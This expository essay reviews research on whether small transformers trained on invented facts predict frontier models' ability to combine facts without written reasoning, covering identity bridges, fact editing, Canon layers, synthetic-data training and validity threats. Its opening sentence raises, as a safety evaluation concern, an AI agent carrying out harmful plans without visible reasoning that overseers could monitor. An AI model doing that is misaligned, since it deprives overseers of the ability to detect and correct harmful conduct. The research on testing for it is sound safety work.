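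In the revised paper, Balesni and colleagues are also more careful about oversight. They note that an AI agent planning something harmful would probably find the relevant facts in its prompt, or know them much better than it knows trivia. They suggest testing directly whether agents can complete harmful tasks without writing out their reasoning.

### A task with no hops

If the trouble is that "Hay" as an answer and "Hay" as an input do not match, the remedy might be simple. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained small models from scratch on single facts, with no two-hop examples. They first checked whether a GPT-2 model treated the two forms as the same by taking its internal state after "Russ", "spouse" and inserting it where "Hay" would stand in the question "Hay", "birthplace". The model would have answered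 "Showing" if the state had represented Hay in a usable way, but it failed completely.

Lin and colleagues then added one trivial task to the training data, in which the model is given "Hay" and has to output "Hay". They call this zero-hop task the identity bridge. Models trained on it could answer two-hop questions about uncombined facts. If each person had only one possible two-hop question, accuracy was close to 100%, including in models built with components from the newer Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma designs. Accuracy fell steadily as Lin and colleagues raised the number of first-hop relations, and therefore the number of two-hop questions per person, to nine.

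To find out how the models did it, they studied a much simpler model with a single layer. For each possible answer, this model just adds up a score from every word in the question:

score of "Showing" = score from "Russ" + score from "spouse" + score from "birthplace"

The relation words mostly determine whether the answer should be a person or a city, so the choice between cities depends on "Russ". During training, "Russ" must come to favour "Hay" as an answer, and the zero-hop task means that "Hay" must favour both "Hay" and "Showing". Ordinary training tends to find solutions in which different inputs share a pattern, so "Russ" takes on the rest of Hay's pattern and comes to favour "Showing" too. Without the zero-hop task, "Russ" favours only "Hay" and "Hay" favours only "Showing". Because they have no answer in common, "Russ" does not come to favour any city over another. Lin and colleagues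 prove that this model, with many entities and one two-hop question per person, answers correctly when trained with the zero-hop task and incorrectly when trained without it.

Lin and colleagues nevertheless call the one-layer solution a shortcut. The model links Russ directly to the city of Showing, without first working out that his spouse is Hay and then looking up Hay's birthplace. This works as long as Russ is linked to only one city. If the data also gives him a boss and a teacher, each with a birthplace, he is linked to three cities, and adding up scores gives the model little way to tell which one is his spouse's birthplace. As the number of questions grew, the standard GPT-2 model's accuracy fell along with the one-layer model's, so Lin and colleagues think it mostly relies on the same shortcut.

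Training with stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights, which have a similar effect, could recover much of the lost accuracy. With either change, the model's internal state after "Russ", "spouse" moved closer to its state for "Hay", which looks more like a real first hop.

The identity bridge supports the argument that the failures come from the experimental setup, because it shows that a small model can fail completely when its training leaves out something as basic as repeating a name. Models learn to repeat words during ordinary training, as Lin and colleagues confirmed in versions of the open model OLMo 2 saved during training. But the success the bridge produces may be partly spurious. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned large models on natural single facts, correct two-hop answers also went together with a stronger direct link from the novel to the city. The models gave the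 right city a higher probability even for an odd prompt about where a novel was born, which left out the author.

The missing zero-hop task also cannot explain why Llama 3 failed on Russ and Hay. Llama 3 can presumably repeat the word "Hay" when asked, yet it could not combine two newly learned facts about Hay. The ability to copy a name is apparently not enough if the fine-tuning never connects that ability with the result of the first lookup.

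### New facts in a finished model

Frontier models learn most of what they know from ordinary text, but they also learn from fine-tuning. OpenAI offers fine-tuning as a service, which Balesni and colleagues used for GPT-4o, and developers can use it to correct a fact or add a new one. If fine-tuning makes the facts hard to combine, then the experimental setup, though artificial, resembles one way developers use these models.

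Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied this case in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a typical example, a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan and has to name the head of state of that person's country. The fine-tuned models recalled the new fact at least 97% of the time, and the original models knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. On the two-hop questions, however, the fine-tuned models often named the old country's head of state, or just answered "Japan". Accuracy on 213 such questions was as follows:

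| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before fine-tuning | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| New fact, ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New fact, Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Shi's explanation is close to Balesni and colleagues' earlier one. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to output "Japan", but in the middle layers, where the second hop begins to use the bridge entity, the internal state at the phrase "her country of citizenship" is no closer to Japan than before. Shi tested this by replacing that state with the one the original model has when it processes "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%. The model could evidently still perform the second hop when given the bridge entity in the right form.

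The method in the last row of the table builds this into the fine-tuning. It adds a term that pulls the internal state for the phrase towards the state for "Japan", and another that keeps the states for other people's countries from changing. It uses no two-hop examples. By comparison, accuracy was between 27% and 34% when the fine-tuning included practice questions written to teach the model to reason with the new fact.

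Shi also repeated the experiment with fictional people and real entities. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B answered 17% of the two-hop questions, close to the 20% that Balesni and colleagues had found. They took their 20% as proof that the model can combine facts. Shi treats the 17% as the curse, because the model scored 67% when the question named the real entity. The new method raised the two-hop score to 49%. The two readings are compatible, since Balesni and colleagues were concerned with whether the ability exists at all and Shi with how often a user could rely on it.

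Using a somewhat larger model did not solve the problem. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 61% of the questions using its original facts, but only 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. With Shi's method, it answered 78%. A model with 14 billion parameters is still far below frontier scale. The closest evidence from a frontier model is GPT-4o's failure on the invented couples, which was a harder case because both facts were new.

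## The case that small models predict comparisons rather than scores

The arguments so far concern whether a small model's failure predicts that a frontier model will fail too. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, Allen-Zhu (2025) uses small models for a more modest purpose. At FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, he trained models of under 100 million parameters on artificial tasks to compare how fast several architectures learn a skill. Such a comparison could hold for large models even if a small model's score doesn't predict a large model's score.

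### Ranking designs on artificial tasks

Allen-Zhu turned to artificial tasks because ordinary text gives noisy comparisons between model designs at the scale most university groups can afford, about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. At that scale, a better design may raise a benchmark score by 2 points, but changing the random starting weights can move it by 2 to 4. Designs can't be compared on harder skills, because every model he trained at this scale guessed at even the simplest two-hop questions. On artificial tasks, the difference between two designs can be as large as 90% versus 5%.

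He uses five tasks. In Depo, the prompt lists pairs of items in which one item leads to the next, and the model has to name the item k links after a given one. In Brevo, the model has to list everything that a given item depends on in a branching network. In Mano, it has to work out nested sums and products modulo 23. Capo measures how many invented biographies a model can store per parameter, and Lano tests whether it can produce sentences of an artificial grammar.

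Allen-Zhu has the models solve Depo and Mano without writing out any steps because, he argues, writing multiplies the number of steps the architecture can do internally. In his example, a model that takes 4 steps internally and 8 by writing completes 32 steps, but only the 4 depend on the architecture. He also mixes easy and hard cases in the training data, because a model that never sees two-hop examples may learn three-hop ones only after very long training, or by luck.

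Allen-Zhu trains all the models in a comparison for the same number of steps on the same data. If one fails, he concludes only that it learns too slowly, and he describes his results as differences in the "speed of skill acquisition, not absolute capability". On this reading, the failure of Wang and colleagues' model on uncombined facts would reflect one recipe and its training budget.

Depo also differs from the question about Russ's spouse because all the links are in the prompt, so the model never has to recall them from its weights. Mano is closer to that question because the model must use memorised addition and multiplication tables, but the task contains no people or places to link.

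The main product of these experiments is the Canon layer, which adds to each token's internal state a learned weighted sum of the states at that position and the three before it. A standard transformer can pass information between neighbouring tokens only through attention, and the Canon layer provides a more direct route. Adding Canon layers increased the number of parameters by about 0.5% but had large effects on the small models. When Allen-Zhu trained models on a version of Depo with up to 8 links, a standard transformer had near-zero accuracy at 4 links, while one with Canon layers exceeded 50% at 8. Knowledge capacity rose less, by 10% to 15%.

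### Sixty-four larger models

If the rankings are useful, the same designs should win when much larger models train on ordinary text. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tests this with 64 models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Each 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000. Sixteen of the runs compare Meta's Llama design with and without Canon layers. The other 48 use "linear" designs (Mamba2 and improved versions of gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet), which replace attention with a fixed-size memory and so process long texts with less computation.

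Allen-Zhu trained both Llama models in each pair on the same text in the same order, each at its two best learning rates. In every setting, the worse Canon run beat the better standard run on the average of 13 benchmarks, which mostly cover knowledge and common sense. The table gives the best scores without and with Canon layers, including scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving.

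| Parameters and training tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |

The last column shows how much less training text the Canon model needed to reach the standard model's final MMLU score. Allen-Zhu rounds the reduction at 8 billion parameters to 30%. These percentages are rough, especially for the smallest models, because MMLU scores change by 2 to 3 points between consecutive saved versions of a model. The Canon models also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the gains come from both changes combined.

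Allen-Zhu lists the small-model findings that the larger runs could check:

- **Canon layers improve transformers.** This held in every matched comparison.
- **With Canon layers, reduced position encoding works better on texts longer than those in training.** This held too. With 5,000 tokens of background text, the standard Llama models could recall a stated birth year at most 2.6% of the time, against 27% to 70% for the Canon models.
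- **With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2.** It came within 0.3 points of Gated DeltaNet on the benchmark average at every size, though it stayed a point behind on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. It beat Mamba2 by 0.6 to 1.6 points.
- **Canon layers help gated linear attention most, Gated DeltaNet less and Mamba2 least.** Allen-Zhu counts this as confirmed at every size, and training loss does follow the predicted order. The benchmark average does not at 3 billion parameters, where Mamba2 gained 1.2 points and Gated DeltaNet only 0.5.
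- **Linear designs are worse than transformers at retrieving facts from the prompt.** With 500 tokens of unrelated text around five stated birth years, transformers recalled the right one at least 99.5% of the time and linear models 72% to 98%.
- **Linear designs learn multi-hop reasoning more slowly than transformers.** The large runs could not check this, because almost none of the models learned it at all.

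The direction of the effects carried over much better than their size. Canon layers let small models follow two to four times as many links, but raised the larger models' benchmark average by only about a point. The two figures measure different things, since the benchmarks contain little multi-hop reasoning. The larger runs therefore confirm that Canon layers help, but not that they improve multi-hop reasoning, where the small models gained most.

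Allen-Zhu had earlier compared the same designs at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, and nearly all the differences were indistinguishable from noise. The agreement is more impressive because models less than a tenth of that size, trained on artificial data, predicted the trillion-token results better. He cannot tell whether the extra tokens or the better text made the differences visible in the trillion-token runs.

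Allen-Zhu is testing his own programme, though, with a layer he designed and predictions he drew up. The first version of Part 4.1, from May 2025, had no experiments on Gated DeltaNet. He added them in a later version, so the publication dates don't show that he made those predictions before the large runs. His list includes one more prediction, about a lower-compute component for linear designs, but he reports neither the small-scale nor the large-scale runs behind it.

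His standard 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 2.5 points above a comparable model that Nvidia trained on the same data, so a weak baseline does not explain the gains. He has released the recipes, the results and the 16 transformers. He notes that the developers of two much larger open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, have since added a similar mixing of neighbouring tokens. This shows that people working closer to the frontier are interested in the technique, but not how much it helps there. His largest models have about 80 times as many parameters as his small ones but are still far below frontier scale.

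### Three birth years

The two-hop test in Part 4.2 is about as simple as such a test can be. For example, a prompt might list the birth years of Ada (1987), Ben (1962) and Cleo (2004), followed by the facts that Dan was born in the same year as Ben, Eve in the same year as Cleo and Finn in the same year as Ada. The model has to complete the sentence "Dan was born in the year of" by finding that Dan shares a birth year with Ben, then finding Ben's. Picking one of the three years at random would be correct 33.3% of the time.

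Allen-Zhu ran 1,000 such prompts for each model and each length of background text. Without background text, a prompt is about 100 tokens long. Every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within 5 points of guessing. Those transformers reached about 50%, but most of their lead disappeared when he scattered 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the statements. Results were similar for other attributes, such as cities and college names, and for other wordings and answer formats. He reports that models combining attention with linear layers also failed, but gives no figures for them.

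Every model design, at every size, scored at least 99% when it only had to find a single fact (the birth year of one of five people) and there was no background text.

Both facts are in the prompt here, so Wang and colleagues' explanation, that the upper layers lack a copy of the second fact, does not apply. Having too few layers is also an unlikely cause, because the 8-billion-parameter models have 32 layers and Guo and colleagues' three-layer transformer learned a very similar task. Allen-Zhu attributes the failure to the training text, in which clear examples of multi-step reasoning are rare and mixed in with simpler material. Karmim and colleagues also attributed failures to a missing training signal, but for facts stored in the weights.

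The result also shows that a small model's score can greatly overstate what a larger model can do. A small model with Canon layers, trained on Depo, followed eight links more than half the time, while an 8-billion-parameter model with the same layers, trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, could barely follow two.

Allen-Zhu had meant to judge his artificial tasks against training on ordinary text. He ends up arguing nearly the reverse, that the artificial tasks are more sensitive to differences between architectures, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. This has some support, because the benefit of Canon layers was invisible at 100 billion tokens and appeared at a trillion. But the argument can make the small tests impossible to refute, because Allen-Zhu can count large runs that agree as confirmation and dismiss those that show no difference as too insensitive. Large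 runs have not yet confirmed the small-scale results for multi-hop reasoning, the skill that matters most here.

### Why released models may do better

These scores look surprisingly low compared with what released models of similar size can do. For example, Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions without written steps when both facts were in the prompt. That model had been further trained to follow instructions, while Allen-Zhu deliberately tested base models, which have only learned to predict text. The prompts also differed, so it is unclear how much the results conflict.

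Running released models on the two-hop birth-year test would help settle the question. Allen-Zhu compares his models with public ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, on standard benchmarks, but he reports no released model's score on this test. He has published the program that generates the questions, so anyone could run the test cheaply.

One possible cause of the difference is the amount of training text. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models. However, Guo and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B failed when a prompt contained distracting statements, so more text of the usual kind is evidently not enough by itself. In Llama 2, one irrelevant chain of facts halved the probability of the right answer, as expected if the model were choosing at random between the two chains.

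The number of chains also matters because a prompt without a distracting chain contains only one plausible answer. A model can name that answer without connecting anything, so Llama 2's success on such prompts may be spurious. Allen-Zhu's prompts rule this out because they always contain three chains.

Later training is a stronger candidate. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant and one irrelevant chain. Afterwards it usually answered correctly, even when the prompt contained five chains. They had predicted this from their three-layer transformer, which learned to find the bridge entity and use it for a second search, a procedure that works with any number of chains. This is a good example of the kind of transfer Allen-Zhu has in mind, since they used a small model to predict how training would change a much larger one.

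It fits less well with his view, based on his own earlier experiments, that a skill missing after pretraining is hard to add later. In one experiment, a model that had seen only error-free mathematics solutions learned to correct mistakes only if the fine-tuning lasted about as long as the original training. Two-hop lookup in a prompt may be easier to teach than error correction. Guo and colleagues' prompts also follow fixed templates, so their fine-tuned model may have learned something narrower than the general skill.

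The prompt format could also favour instruction-tuned models. Allen-Zhu's test makes the model continue a sentence whose next word should be the year. A chat model that can reply freely may write out the intermediate step first, which any comparison would have to prevent. Different wordings did not help Allen-Zhu's own models, so format probably matters only in combination with later training.

### From invented people to Wikipedia questions

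Allen-Zhu recommends putting simple two-hop examples, real or artificial, into the training text from early on. Artificial examples are useful only if a skill learned on invented facts also works on natural ones. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using released models that had finished their ordinary training. Their four main models were Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning with about 4 billion.

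Kabra and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 questions from one of four datasets. A computer program generated the questions from templates. In one dataset, PhantomWiki, the prompt contains articles about 25 fictional people, and a question might be "Who is the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The other datasets consist of arithmetic word problems, family trees, and puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The training method was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and is rewarded only for its final answer.

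Kabra and colleagues then tested the models on five benchmarks based on Wikipedia or Wikidata. The prompts mixed the relevant passages with irrelevant ones. All four models improved on all five benchmarks. Performance was measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. After training on PhantomWiki, the smallest model's F1 scores were 56% to 131% higher than before. Its written reasoning also contained the correct intermediate answers more often, although the training had never rewarded them.

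The invented data contained no fact that could help with the benchmarks, so the models must have learned something more general. Part of what they learned was just how to present an answer. When Kabra and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 1.5B only for putting its answer between the right markers, its F1 on the HotpotQA benchmark rose from 0.02 to 0.43. They conclude that the other models' gains came entirely from combining facts better, but this seems too strong for Qwen3 1.7B. Rewarding format alone raised its HotpotQA score from 0.59 to 0.64, more than half of its improvement from training on the word problems.

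The gains were also less consistent in two larger models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both started from higher scores, and Kabra and colleagues had to use worse training settings for them because of a shortage of memory. The experiment is evidence against the idea that invented worlds are too artificial to teach a model anything useful outside them. But it does not show that training on invented facts would help a model combine facts in a single forward pass, because all the models had the facts in the prompt and wrote out their reasoning.

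Kabra and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning on the word problems with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a worked solution.

| | Invented word problems (accuracy) | HotpotQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, before | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| with reinforcement learning | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, before | 0.14 | 0.59 |
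| with supervised fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| with reinforcement learning | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The smaller model did better with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning on the invented problems, but the order reversed on the natural questions. Someone who chose a training method using only the invented problems would have picked the worse one for the natural questions. Both tests used the same model, so the reversal came from the change of task, not model size. Allen-Zhu's confirmed rankings concern architectures, and this case suggests that rankings of training methods may be less dependable.

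## What a comparison between a small model and a frontier system can establish

Kabra and colleagues could trace their reversal to the change of task because they tested the same model on both tasks. Comparisons between small transformers and frontier models rarely isolate a single difference in this way, since the models differ in size, training text and much else. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a way to work out what such a comparison can show. They treat research on large models as a problem of cause and effect and take their categories from the social sciences.

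### Effects and scores

Suppose a developer wants to know whether adding combined facts to the training text would improve a model's two-hop accuracy. König and colleagues call the change a treatment, a, and the measured result an outcome, y. The training recipe is ψ. The treatment effect is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

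Here E is the average over repeated training runs, and ∅ means leaving the recipe alone.

Training a frontier model many times to measure this directly costs too much, so researchers run the experiment under a cheaper recipe, ψ′, which serves as a proxy. The result carries over if the two effects are equal:

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

In the biography experiment by Karmim and colleagues, the best mixture of combined facts raised two-hop accuracy from 0.01 to 0.76 for the people those facts described, a gain of 0.75. A frontier model that already scored 0.60 on such questions could gain at most 0.40, so the two effects could not be the same size even if the added text helped a great deal. Researchers often need to show only that the effect has the same sign in both models.

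Two recipes can also meet the condition while starting from very different scores, which fits Allen-Zhu's choice to compare designs instead of predicting scores.

### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a conclusion can fail.

Statistical validity concerns whether an estimate from a limited, noisy sample is reliable. In Balesni and colleagues' test with three intervening triplets, accuracy was about 5% with one random seed and 25% with another, so neither figure is a good estimate on its own.

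Internal validity concerns whether the proposed cause of a reliable difference actually produced it. Suppose a 2026 model can combine facts that a 2023 model could not, and also has a new kind of attention. The new attention may have contributed nothing to the improvement, because the developer will also have changed the training text.

External validity is whether a real effect also holds under a different training recipe. For example, combined facts helped the small biography model, but they may or may not help a frontier model.

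A study has construct validity if its treatment and outcome match the research question. Balesni and colleagues taught large models about Russ and Hay by fine-tuning, which may not resemble how a model learns facts in its original training. König and colleagues describe a similar problem in privacy research, where experimenters often fine-tune a model on the same examples several times to measure how much it memorises. In its original training, a model typically sees an example once and soon forgets it, so these experiments overstate how much private text would leak. Fine-tuning on isolated couples could also mislead, by understating how well a model combines facts.

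Small-model experiments are strong on the first two kinds of validity because researchers can repeat them and change one thing at a time. Their main weakness is external validity. Researchers who study released models can examine models of the right size but struggle to establish what caused a difference.

### Why a small model is not a miniature frontier model

König and colleagues use the term "proxy model" only for a model that follows the original recipe with much less computation. In one case they cite, developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the computation. But several groups have found that such predictions hold only while the mix of training text stays the same, and an experiment on invented facts replaces the training text altogether.

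DeepSeek-V4-Pro differs from a small model in many ways besides size. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek (2026), has published the model's size, architecture and training methods, and estimates that its reasoning trails the best closed models by three to six months. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its internal networks. The table compares it with the biography experiment. "Too pessimistic" means that the small model could fail where the larger one would succeed, and "too optimistic" means the reverse.

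| What differs | Biography experiment | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Possible error in predicting the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 to 774 million | 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active for each token | Too pessimistic, if the skill needs a minimum size |
| Architecture | Standard attention | Compressed attention, many expert networks | Unclear |
| Training text | Biographies of 100,000 invented people | 33 trillion tokens of varied text | Too pessimistic, if ordinary text already combines facts; too optimistic, if clean examples make the skill easier to learn |
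| Vocabulary | Ordinary word pieces, used only for names and stock phrases | Word pieces used in many contexts | Too pessimistic, if wider use of a word helps the model connect facts |
| Repetition | 60 million distinct tokens, read about 650 times | Famous facts in many contexts, obscure ones in few | Too optimistic about recalling single facts; too pessimistic about combining them, if repetition favours memorising |
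| Length of text read at once | 512 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens | Too pessimistic, if facts far apart in a document help |
| Later training | Fine-tuning on short questions | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, then merging of specialist models | Too pessimistic, if later training teaches the skill |

Some of the possible errors would raise the estimate and others would lower it, and nobody knows how large each one is, so a researcher cannot simply adjust a small model's score for them. Small-model studies also differ in their details. For example, Wang and colleagues gave every entity its own token, so the model doesn't have to assemble a name from pieces, but it also loses any meaning the pieces might carry.

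It is especially hard to judge whether a model has seen the same facts enough times. Karmim and colleagues trained all three sizes of model on 39.3 billion tokens, or about 317 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 51 for the largest. They take this as a sign that the models had trained for long enough, because both figures exceed the usual guideline of about 20. However, that guideline comes from ordinary text, so it is little help in estimating how many times a model must see the same biographies before it starts to combine facts from them. Wang and colleagues' model needed about 50 times as much training to combine facts as to memorise them.

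The method of later training matters too. Karmim and colleagues mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a model whose earlier training had included no combined facts, LoRA raised two-hop accuracy for the first group of people only to 0.08. Fine-tuning all the weights raised it to 0.99, but accuracy on single facts about the second group then fell to 0.01. The later training of a frontier model is far broader than either procedure.

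### From 774 million to 1.6 trillion parameters

Even if size were the only difference, the small-model results would cover only a small part of the range of sizes up to a frontier system. In the biography experiment, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1% from 124 to 774 million parameters, a factor of about 6.2, or 2.6 doublings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 2,070 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, which is another 11 doublings that the experiment did not test.

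The distance depends on what one counts. By the parameters active for each token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only about 63 times as large, or six doublings. By training computation, which is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, the gap is much wider:

(49 billion × 33 trillion) ÷ (774 million × 39.3 billion) ≈ 53,000

This is over 50 times the gap in the successful prediction that König and colleagues cite, and in that case the recipe stayed the same.

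A flat line over such a short range is compatible with very different futures. Take an invented formula in which a model with N parameters answers by genuine combination in this share of cases:

1 ÷ (1 + (20 billion ÷ N)²)

The share would be 0.004% at 124 million parameters, 0.03% at 354 million and 0.15% at 774 million. With a 1% success rate from guessing added, all three scores would round to 1%. At 49 billion parameters the share would be 86%, and at 1.6 trillion almost 100%. A model family that never learned to combine facts would also have scores that round to 1% at the three smaller sizes. No evidence supports the formula, but those three scores do not rule it out.

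Karmim and colleagues could have made their argument about a missing training signal from a single model size. Testing three sizes adds some support, because the flat results rule out a skill that appears between 124 and 774 million parameters under this training recipe.

### Abilities that appear above a threshold

An ability could plausibly appear only in larger models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models cannot predict it. König and colleagues conclude that a model too small to have the ability cannot be used as a proxy to study it at all. If every version of the small model scores zero, the experimenter cannot tell a helpful change from a useless one.

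Allen-Zhu's test with three birth years may be a small case of this, since only his 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than guessing. Had he stopped at 3 billion, he would have seen no clear improvement with size. The larger transformers also had more layers (32, compared with 24 and 26 in the smaller ones), so even this well-controlled comparison does not show whether width or depth caused the improvement.

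In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. One-layer models were perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. Some models succeeded once they had three layers. Scaling up only the width of the one-layer model would have made the failure look permanent.

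### Scores that hide progress

A threshold can also come from the scoring. Under exact match, an answer counts only if every token is right. Suppose a birth date takes four tokens, and the model gives each correct token a probability p once the earlier ones are right. If it picks its tokens at random according to these probabilities, it produces the whole date with probability p⁴:

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole date |
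|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 66% |

The probability of each token triples between the first two rows, but the score stays close to zero. Karmim and colleagues scored their models by exact match and always took the most probable token, which can hide even more improvement, because a model gets no credit for moving the right city from fiftieth place to second.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many emergent abilities are artefacts of such scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their evidence that accuracy jumps while the probability of the correct tokens improves smoothly with scale. If the two-hop failure were such an artefact, researchers could detect the beginnings of the skill in small models by recording these probabilities.

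The threshold does not always disappear, though. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues gave two multiple-choice tests to versions of language models saved during training. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only after the model's loss on its training text had fallen below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Du and colleagues therefore define an emergent ability by the loss at which it appears, instead of by model size.

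Du and colleagues' definition relies on a loss threshold measured on ordinary text, which makes it hard to apply to small models trained on invented facts. A model can reach a very low loss on 100,000 stock biographies because they are so predictable, but that loss doesn't show how the model would do on ordinary text. There is therefore no obvious way to place it above or below the threshold.

For two-hop questions, the best check so far is evidence against hidden progress, at least in one setup. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment on invented couples, Llama 3 gave the correct cities no more probability than shuffled ones. The same measurement on small models trained from scratch would show whether they have made progress that their 1% score doesn't reflect.

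### Luck in a single training run

Two models with the same size and training data can also end up with different abilities, because training begins from random weights. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition models from hundreds of random seeds, and at many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A plot of one run per size could still show a sudden jump if the run at one size failed and the run at the next succeeded.

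The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on the loss of the worst-predicted token in each answer, so scoring does not explain them. The clusters separated models that had learned the skill from those that had not. The smallest size at which any run succeeded was well below the size at which most runs did.

The researchers also tested released models. For each of 80 seeds, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then trained it further on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The resulting models formed two clusters. One scored near 0% because its models did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four choices. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around or above 25%. This experiment tests format learning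 more than reasoning, but it shows that the pattern also occurs outside toy models.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause using Pythia, a family of open models with saved versions from throughout training. They examined ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten seeds did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The skill appeared abruptly, at a different time for each seed and earlier on average in larger models.

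The improvement coincided with a change in where the model directed its attention. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the change, they recovered most of the improvement. Answering two-hop questions also relies on attention to carry the bridge entity to a later position, so luck could matter there too, although none of the tasks they tested required combining stored facts.

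A single failed run is weak evidence that a model of a given size cannot learn a skill. If 10% of runs would succeed, three runs would all fail 73% of the time, because 0.9³ is about 0.73. An experimenter would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Karmim and colleagues averaged each main result over five seeds and found a spread below 0.006, but those seeds varied the fine-tuning and evaluation, so the small spread does not show what repeating the much longer original training would have produced.

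### Forecasting large models from smaller ones

Work on forecasting suggests how much could be gained from better measurement. Many methods predict a large model's benchmark score by estimating its loss from smaller models, then converting that loss into accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) points out that one such method was built for multiple-choice questions and that it isn't obvious how to adapt it to exact match, the measure most two-hop studies use.

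Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, add that a forecast fails if the relationship changes between the small models and the large one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark tasks extrapolate reliably. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable, and describes attempts to predict them from simpler tasks that improve earlier and correlate with the later skill. Finding the bridge entity might be such a task for two-hop reasoning, since Wang and colleagues' model could do it even when it missed the final answer.

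Other researchers aim only to choose between training datasets before paying for the large run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses its measurements to rank models, and *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) looks for small-scale measures that correlate with a large model's reasoning score, for example when going from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. These methods resemble Allen-Zhu's, but their small models are much more like the target than a transformer trained on invented facts is.

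### What outsiders cannot see in released models

Testing frontier models directly avoids extrapolating from small ones, but researchers then know little about the models they are comparing. Developers of closed models often keep even the number of parameters secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to estimate that number from how many questions about obscure facts a model answers correctly, but has to leave the true figure blank for Anthropic's Claude models. Its estimates for four versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 range from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion parameters, although all four have a published size of 1 trillion. Errors this large would obscure the differences between many models of similar size.

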